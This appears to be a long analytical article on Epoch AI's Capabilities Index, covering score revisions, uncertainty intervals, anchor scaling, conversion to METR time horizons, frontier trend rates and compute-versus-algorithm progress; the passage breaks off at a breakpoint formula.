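Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change another's score. In the earlier example, only model B linked Middle and Hard, and its scores put Hard 3 units above Middle. Suppose a new model, D, scores 73% on Middle and 27% on Hard. D's scores put Hard only 2 units above Middle, so the combined estimate is about 2.5. Model C, whose only score was 50% on Hard, falls from 6 to 5.5 even though nobody has retested it.

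Comparing two of Epoch's tables shows how large such revisions are. Each cell gives the score, with its 90% interval in brackets.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 (139.5–152.5) | 143.8 (140.5–157.8) | −1.5 |
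| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | +0.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 (94.0–125.1) | 122.6 (117.3–125.6) | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 (5.3–72.7) | 62.9 (46.7–77.7) | +11.1 |

The largest changes were among the weakest models. The scores of the ten highest-scoring models in the December data, excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, changed by an average of only 0.7 points. Small changes can still reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier table and slightly behind it in the later one.

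Most of the intervals also narrowed, with GPT-4's going from 18 points wide to 9. The most likely cause is that more benchmark results were available. The Bayesian model can't be the cause, because Epoch was still using bootstrap samples in September. More data doesn't guarantee a narrower interval, though, and Qwen3-Max's grew from 13 points to 17.

The two tables also include different models. The December analysis added models from before 2023, some with only three scores. Epoch AI found that adding them hardly changed the rankings. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place, and the third-largest was a single place. The gaps between models' scores could still have changed.

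The switch to the Bayesian model changed scores by a similar amount. Bogaart and colleagues report an average change of about 1 point for models stronger than GPT-4.

Scores are therefore best compared within the same refit. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in mid-September, and *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October gave it 166, before the change of method. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so its apparent gain over Fable 5.1 is 10 points using the September score but 8 using the October one.

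### Which gaps exceed the uncertainty

The four highest-scoring models in the September table were Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Their intervals are each about 6 points wide, so the data don't establish which of the four was best. Fable 5 counts as a new frontier record, but its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.8 points.

Fable 5's interval extends about 3.2 points to either side of its score, and Opus 5's about 2.9. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the difference between their scores extends √(3.2² + 2.9²), or about 4.3 points, to either side. By this rough calculation, a gap of 4 or 5 points between two leading models is probably real, and a gap of 1 or 2 is not much evidence either way.

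Two models' intervals can overlap even when the gap between their scores is larger than the uncertainty in that gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 points below Fable 5, and the same calculation gives a range of about 3.8 points for the difference, but the top of Opus 4.8's interval was slightly above the bottom of Fable 5's. The true range may be narrower because leading models often take the same tests, so a mistake about a test's difficulty tends to raise or lower their scores together and partly cancels out when we compare them.

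By this standard, Fable 5.2's lead of about 5 points over GPT-6 Astra in November is probably real. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is much less certain, because a 72% probability that Astra is ahead leaves a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is at least as capable.

### What the intervals leave out

A credible interval does not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks. To show how much this choice matters, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimates models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in one field. In mid-September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but 3 points ahead in software engineering, so an index with more programming benchmarks could have put Fable 5.1 first.

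Another source of error is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training and so scores higher than it would on new questions. If contamination added 5 percentage points to every score, a model in the middle of the range would gain about 1 ECI point on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 2.5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Adding more contaminated scores would narrow the interval around the estimate without removing this error.

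Developers can also train for particular benchmarks without seeing the questions, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting. That doesn't solve contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will score well whoever runs the test. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far open models trail the best closed ones.

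The intervals also depend on the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Suppose a model is unusually good at programming and has scores on four programming tests, each of which measures its capability to within about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the average would be accurate to within about 1 point. But the model's strength in programming raises all four scores together, so the average could still be off by about 2 points, and the published interval would be too narrow.

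## What one ECI point means

One ECI point is a twentieth of the capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch takes the capabilities C from the fit and converts them with a formula that puts these two anchor models at 130 and 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

A score of zero doesn't mean a model has no abilities, and a weak enough model could score below it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, percentage differences between scores don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but in the original paper's raw units the two models score 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. Epoch AI compares the index to chess Elo scores, which also have no maximum, and warns that it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

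Ho and colleagues suggest measuring distances in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many researchers have used both models. That jump is about 24 ECI points, so Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is one jump beyond GPT-5. Ho and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. People's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the fit doesn't include, and nobody can work out from the size of a jump which tasks a future model will be able to do.

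### Converting the paper's raw units

The anchors are 0.84 raw units and 20 points apart, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. The table converts some of the paper's capabilities to points and compares them with the scores that Epoch AI published when it launched the index.

| Model | Raw units | Converted to ECI | ECI at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
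| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) | 2.22 | 139.8 | 139.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.9 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |

Most of the conversions are within a point, but o3's is 2.4 points too high. The paper and the index used different sets of scores, so no single conversion can match all the models. The paper's 2.65 is also for GPT-5 at high effort instead of medium, but this makes little difference because the high-effort version scored 149.6 at launch.

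The factor of 24 applies to only one fit. When Ho and colleagues added scores from before 2023, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 raw units to 0.99. Scaling the smaller gap to match the index gives about 25 points per raw unit instead of 23. Epoch's current Bayesian model defines its provisional units differently, so the factor doesn't apply to it.

### How the anchors affect scores and rates

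Every score depends on the estimated gap between the anchors. Suppose the true gap was 0.92 raw units, but the fit estimated 0.84 because GPT-5 scored low by chance on a few benchmarks. If frontier capability grew by 0.3 raw units a year in one period and 0.6 in the next, the index would show 7.1 and then 14.3 points a year, instead of 6.5 and 13.0. The error inflates both rates by about 10%, but the second is still twice the first.

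Errors that stretch the whole scale do not affect the ratio, but other errors can. GPT-5 is also one of the frontier models used to estimate the trend, so an error in its estimated capability can slightly change the trend in raw units too.

A mistake at Anthropic shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. The company calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who had worked with both Epoch and METR, Anthropic at first assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. The October version has 134.3 points in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. If Epoch assigned it 130 instead and kept GPT-5 at 150, the gap between the two models would grow from 15.7 points to 20, and every yearly rate would rise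 by 27%.

Stretching the scale also changes some models' scores more than others. If the gap between the anchors is wrong by 5%, a score of 140 shifts by half a point, but Fable 5.2's score of 174 shifts by about 2 points.

Two indices can share the same anchors and still have different units. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch built a separate index for mathematics and, as on the ECI, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point on that index is a twentieth of the gap between the two models in mathematics. The gap would be 20 points on both indices even if GPT-5 had improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more in mathematics than in other fields.

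### Whether the scale is linear

Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that "in theory" a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Part of this follows from the equation, because with a logistic curve a 10-point gain always adds the same amount to the log-odds of the expected score on a given benchmark. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it adds 2.1 and so multiplies the odds by about 8. The expected score rises from 25% at ECI 140 to 72% at 150 and 96% at 160, so equal gains in ECI can add very different numbers of percentage points.

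The steps are equal in this sense because Epoch chose the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% as the same gain in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, which fitted the real scores about as well. With the straight line, the first gain is about three times the second. The choice of curve probably has a modest effect in practice, because most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly coincide.

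Other scales could differ much more. One could start at 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and double with every 10 ECI points, so that a model at 140 gets 2, GPT-5 gets 4 and a model at 160 gets 8. The models would keep the same order, and anyone could convert the numbers back to ECI and predict the same benchmark scores. But the step from 150 to 160 ECI would be twice as large as the step from 140 to 150.

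The argument for Epoch's scale is that it lets one curve, shifted and stretched, describe every benchmark. On the doubling scale, each benchmark would need a lopsided curve with its own shape. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a scale, but it doesn't show that equal steps are equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

About 10 ECI points separate LLaMA-13B (99.9) from LLaMA-65B (109.7), and about 10 separate DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) from GPT-5 (150). Meta released the two LLaMA models together in February 2023. They came from the same training recipe, but the larger one has five times as many parameters. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 followed seven months later. The index doesn't measure how much work or insight either gain took. The gap between the LLaMA models is also poorly measured, since the 90% interval for LLaMA-13B runs from 90 to 106.

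Effort could be measured by the computing power used in training. Within three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. At their average slope, a gain of 10 ECI points required about 12 times as much compute, whatever the model's starting score. Equal gains are therefore equally hard if effort is measured in multiples of compute, but in absolute terms each 10-point gain takes about 12 times as much additional compute as the one before. The estimates for individual families ranged from 8 times to about 33 times, and each family had only four models.

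Equal gains in ECI can also differ in how useful they are. Going from 50% to 92% on a benchmark takes as many ECI points as going from 90% to 99%. Someone who can use a system only if it fails less than 2% of the time would get nothing from the first gain but might benefit greatly from the second.

Epoch is more cautious than the word "linear" suggests. It notes that other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, may not rise in a straight line with ECI. It also says that the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself, but that a change in that number shows faster or slower progress. Interpreting a change this way assumes that equal steps are comparable across the scale, and the argument that progress sped up in 2024 makes the same assumption.

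### Translating points into time horizons

Time horizons give the scale a more concrete meaning. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a METR time horizon, and used a random 60% of them to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They kept the other 40% for testing. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, although it tests programming as METR's tasks largely do, had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about 10 models, and a high R² is much easier to get by chance with so few.

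The time horizon doubles when 3.69C rises by ln 2, or 0.693. This requires C to rise by 0.188 raw units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch's rule of thumb, based on the data at the index's launch, is 5 points per doubling. One ECI point thus corresponds to a time horizon about 15% to 17% longer. The small difference between the two rates compounds. Over the 44 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, the horizon grows about 900-fold at 4.5 points per doubling and 450-fold at 5.

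The formula also shows why equal ECI gains need not be equally useful. A 5-point gain adds about 10 minutes to the time horizon from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level, but about three and a half hours from GPT-5's level.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released revised estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170, with more than twice as many tasks that take people at least 8 hours. The table compares the old and new estimates with the formula.

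| Model | Formula | METR, original tasks | METR, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The formula is roughly right over a fiftyfold range, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is less than half the measured horizon. The gap may be another sign of the Claude models' strength in programming.

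The revision also changed the number of ECI points per doubling. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 points apart in Epoch's September scores. METR originally estimated 4.7 doublings between them, or 5.1 points per doubling, which matches Epoch's rule well. In January, it revised the estimate to 5.9 doublings, or 4.0 points per doubling. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

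The two scales agree partly because their methods are similar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, so a doubling of task length plays much the same role in METR's equation as a fixed number of points does in Epoch's. The close fit between the scales therefore doesn't show that either one spaces the models correctly.

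*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ECI points reflect difficulty for AI, a doubling in task length should correspond to fewer points in that range than above it, and a single conversion rate between points and doublings can only be an average.

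### Whether the translation holds for newer models

At least one early prediction for a newer model was too low. In December 2025, Aigazine reported that Epoch had used ECI scores to predict a horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a relationship with an R² of 0.92. METR's January estimate was 5.3 hours. The next table applies the paper's formula to Opus 4.5 and two later models, converting their ECI scores back to raw units.

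| Model | ECI | Formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 to 169 | 36 to 57 hours | about a work week |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For each Claude model, the formula's value is a little over half the estimate but within its 95% interval. By then, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Under the formula, 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of about 161, which GPT-5.5 Pro had passed in April.

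For a few months, predictions for the leading models were almost impossible to check. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an R² above 0.99 between the AECI and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and predicted a horizon of 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a different combined score, found an R² of 0.977 for 14 models and predicted 16 hours. Both scores fit past models closely, but their predictions for the next one differed by a factor of 2.5.

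METR then tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It could establish only that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours, but it measured the horizon for an 80% success rate at 3.1 hours, well below the 5.5 hours predicted from the AECI. This doesn't clearly show that the prediction was wrong, because the AECI score belonged to a different version of the model. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up by the same consultant, points out that the score was for the later launch version, which did substantially better on some hacking tests.

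METR added longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The formula's range for Astra includes a 40-hour work week. At Epoch's September estimate of 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 4.2 points, close to the paper's 4.5. The relation therefore still seems to hold roughly, although METR's horizons are now among the index's inputs.

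The number of ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon is better established than the length of the horizon at any given score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about 5 ECI points.

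Using a different set of tasks can change the estimated hours even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from WeirdML problems, and gives 24 minutes for GPT-4's June 2023 version and nearly 38 hours for Opus 4.6. These models are 33 ECI points apart, so the horizon doubles every 5.0 points, as in Epoch's rule. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is about three times METR's.

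## How many points a year the frontier gains

Epoch measures the speed of progress by fitting a straight line to the scores of frontier models against their release dates. The slope of the line is the number of points gained per year.

### What the frontier counts

The frontier is a running maximum, so a weaker release can't lower it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, only 18 of about 230 models raised it.

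Ignoring the rest makes sense because many are small, cheap models that developers never meant to be the best available. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. An average over all releases would fall if developers released more models like Luna, even if their best models improved.

But picking the highest score also favours models whose scores are too high by chance. If four models are equally capable, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points (roughly the uncertainty for the leading models in September), the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. This bias affects the slope of the line only if it changes over time. It may have grown, because GPT-4 had no close rivals in 2023, while the top four models in September 2026 were within 1.5 points of each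 other. If the bias grew from nothing to 2 points over those three and a half years, it would add about 0.6 points a year to the measured rate.

A lucky high score also makes it harder for later models to count as part of the frontier. In the September data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, so GPT-4 Turbo missed the frontier by 0.2 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

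Each record-setting model counts once, however long it leads. GPT-4 led for about a year, according to Epoch AI, and o3-pro led for two months, but each is one point on the chart. The line therefore shows how good a new record should be on a given date. The best model available on that date is usually somewhat below the line because it came out weeks or months earlier.

The dates are release dates, which come after developers finish their models. The delay affects the slope only if it changes over time. If developers' best internal models improve by 14 points a year for two years while the delay grows by three months, the released frontier gains only 12.3 points a year.

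Even a model's release date can be unclear. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about half a point in those two weeks. A strong model can also be missing from the analysis. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, but it isn't among the record-setters in the September analysis.

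### The first estimate

Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to the frontier models in their data from 2023 onwards. They found a gain of 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At about 24 points per raw unit, that is 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16.

The paper describes a year's progress as similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which it estimates at 0.56 units. OpenAI released the two models only about five months apart, but GPT-4.5 was already behind the frontier when it came out, at 2.09 units against 2.28 for o1, so the gap between them overstates how far the frontier moved in those five months.

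The paper gives two doubling times for METR's time horizon at this rate, around 5 months in the main text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote is right if the paper's conversion formula holds. The horizon then doubles with every 0.188 raw units, which takes 0.34 years, or 4.1 months, at this rate. The interval for the rate gives doubling times from 3.4 to 5.0 months, so 5 months is at the slow end.

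Ho and colleagues extrapolated their line to about 4.4 raw units in October 2028, or an ECI of about 192. Working backwards at the same rate puts the line at 152 in October 2025 and 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record that June. ProPakistani reported its score as 161, and Epoch had revised it to 162.5 by September. Eight months in, the forecast was therefore within about 1.5 points of the record.

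### The September 2026 trend

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that the reasoning frontier had gained 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier 6. Its published trend values give 14.2 and 6.4 before rounding, so the reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep.

The reasoning line uses 13 models. The last column shows how far each score is above or below the line.

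| Reasoning model | Release | ECI | Difference from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
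| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

The models stay close to the line throughout, with no sign of a bend. The slope hardly depends on where the series starts or ends. Leaving out o1-mini changes it to 13.9 points a year, and leaving out Fable 5 changes it to 14.0.

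The non-reasoning line uses ten models.

| Non-reasoning model | Release | ECI | Difference from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | +1.0 |
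| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | February 2025 | 135.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | +2.1 |

Here the scores follow a curve, starting well above the line, dropping below it and ending above it again. The record barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4, and then non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year is an average of these two periods.

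This rate also depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model in the first 11 months. A line through the other nine models rises by 10.8 points a year. With GPT-4 included, the slope is 8.8 points a year if its score is at the low end of its 90% interval (120.8) and 4.7 if it is at the high end (130.1). Leaving GPT-4 out would be wrong because its long lead was real, but this sensitivity to one model makes the rate far less certain than the rate for reasoning models.

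Epoch counts the last five models in the table because each was the best non-reasoning model when it came out, but none held the overall record. o1-mini had reached 136.6 before any of them was released, and o1 had reached 142.7 by the time of GPT-4.5. The five earlier models, which did hold the overall record, gained only 2.3 points a year.

Neither slope includes the jump from the non-reasoning line to the reasoning line. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The overall frontier gained 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5, or about 11 a year, and nearly 5 of the 36 came from this jump. The jump also helps explain why Ho and colleagues' single line, which covers both periods, rises almost as fast as the reasoning line.

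### How Epoch sorted the models

Epoch counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven that it lists by name: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counts every later model as reasoning.

The second half of the rule is wrong for some models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Counting it as a reasoning model doesn't affect the reasoning line, because its score of 140.6 was far below the record. But it would have set a non-reasoning record, and adding it to the non-reasoning line would raise that line's slope from 6.4 to about 7.0 points a year.

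Epoch also made a judgement about where to start. It treats GPT-4 as the first true frontier model in its data, although LLaMA-65B came out three weeks earlier and had the highest score at the time, 109.7. Starting with LLaMA-65B would add a jump of 16 points in the first three weeks, which would reflect gaps in the data much more than progress in AI. Epoch's earlier report *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* included older models and estimated the date of the change from the data. It put the two rates at about 8 and 15 points a year.

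### The prediction band

Epoch also published a 90% band around each line, which shows where the next record-setting model should score. It combines uncertainty about the scores with the scatter of models around the line. The probability that a record-setter released at time t scores at most x is

F(x | t) = (1/D) Σ F_ν((x − a − bt)/s)

The sum runs over D = 500 bootstrap samples, the imitation data sets that Epoch used to estimate uncertainty before November. Epoch refits the line to each sample and gets an intercept a, a slope b and a typical distance s between the models and the line. F_ν is the distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with thicker tails that account for estimating the scatter from only a few models. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average of the 500 distributions. The slopes from the same refits give a 90% interval for the yearly rate.

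The reasoning line gives 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a band from 164.5 to 174.1. Scatter in the published scores (s is about 1.2 points) would alone produce a band of only about 2 points on either side, so most of the width comes from uncertainty about the scores themselves.

The band extends much further above the line than below it, probably in part because of the anchor models. If the estimated gap between them is 10% too small, a prediction that should be 18 points above GPT-5 comes out 2.0 points too high. If the gap is 10% too large, the prediction comes out only 1.6 points too low.

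The formula leaves out the error that comes from fitting a line to only 13 scattered models. The slope would be slightly different if developers had happened to release slightly better or worse models, and the bootstrap doesn't cover this because it uses the same models each time. Including this error would widen the November band by only a few tenths of a point at each end.

### The models of late 2026

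Epoch collected the data for this trend on 1 September 2026. Models released after that date can test the trend, because their scores were not used to fit it. One of them is GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Line on that date | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166, later 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
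| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 166 | 166.8 | 163.4 to 172.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 |

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra its first score, 166, which was less than a point above the trend line. By 23 October, Epoch had raised it to 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol then had 168 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. Gemini 4 Argon was slightly below the line, but this isn't evidence against the trend, which only predicts the scores of record-setting models.

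Fable 5.2 is the exception, scoring about 6 points above the line. None of the 13 models used to fit the line was more than 2.2 points from it. At the predicted rate, the frontier would not have reached 174 until April 2027, five months later. Hong names GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the index, which implies it scored at least about 169.

Bogaart and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the "pre-Astra trend" for reasoning models predicted. They don't define the phrase, but they link to the September analysis, so they almost certainly mean the line that ends with Fable 5. Leaving out the newer models is the right way to test a forecast. Adding Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174 would raise the slope to about 16 points a year, and Fable 5.2 would then appear closer to the trend partly because its own score had helped set the trend.

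The comparison is still slightly unfair, because the line and the new score come from different refits. The change to a Bayesian model in early November seems to contribute little to the problem, since Astra scored 169 points both before and after it.

New benchmark results may matter more. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page with scores from after the September analysis, gives GPT-5.2 a score of 155 and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 152, up from 153.3 and 150.0 in September. GPT-5 Pro rose by less than a point and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The highest score of any model on the same page is 173, which suggests that Fable 5.2 has since lost a point. If the scores of recent record-setters have risen by 1 or 2 points, a new line through them would be at about 169 or 170 in November, and Fable 5.2 would be 3 or 4 points above it instead of 6.

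The change of refit probably explains a third to a half of the gap. The rest is still larger than any earlier miss, but it comes from one model, as Bogaart and colleagues also point out. They mention that AI systems could be speeding up progress by contributing to AI research, a possibility Anthropic tracks with the slope of its own version of the index.

### More compute or better algorithms

Frontier models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because better methods get more out of the same amount. Ho and colleagues separate these two causes with the equation

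C = k ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability in raw units, and F is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its final training run. The number k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If two models have the same training compute and one is 0.3 units more capable, its b is 0.3 higher.

They set k to 0.168, the average slope within the three families of Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. They then calculated b for every model with known training compute and measured how fast b rose among frontier models. They excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model, because F doesn't include the compute used for the larger model.

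By this estimate, b rises by 0.297 units a year, equivalent to about 7 ECI points. For capability to stay the same, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, each year.

That leaves about 0.25 of the 0.55 units a year to come from extra compute. With a k of 0.168, this requires training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. If developers stopped increasing compute and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the frontier would gain about 7 points a year instead of 13. This split is approximate because Ho and colleagues could calculate b only from models with known training compute.

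The estimate is also very uncertain. The Llama families give annual reductions in compute from about 4-fold to 20-fold, and including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. The gain at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 2 to 12 ECI points. A lower k raises the estimated reduction in compute for two reasons. Extra compute explains less of the progress, so more of it is attributed to algorithms, and making up for a given difference in b takes a larger multiple of compute. Llama 3.1 has the lowest k, at 0.12, and gives the 20-fold figure. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to exclude it.

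They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Annual reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Following the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Estimating k from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Estimating the effects of compute and release date together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
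| Comparing models of similar capability directly | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The figure of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them attributes to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. The direct comparison avoids estimating k, but it relies on very few models. Ho and colleagues cite Grok 4 and GPT-5, which performed similarly although GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later. Treating that as a monthly rate would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

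All these methods assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If a new algorithm works best in very large training runs, k changes, and the reduction in compute depends on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. The equation also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models use much more of it than earlier models did, so part of the measured gain attributed to algorithms comes from using more compute after training.

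## Whether progress sped up in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published in December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier gained about 8 ECI points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that.

### The December 2025 analysis

Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis, which gave it 149 models over four years. Seventeen of them set a record when they came out. Epoch fitted two straight lines to the 17 scores and required the lines to meet at the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes:

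score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

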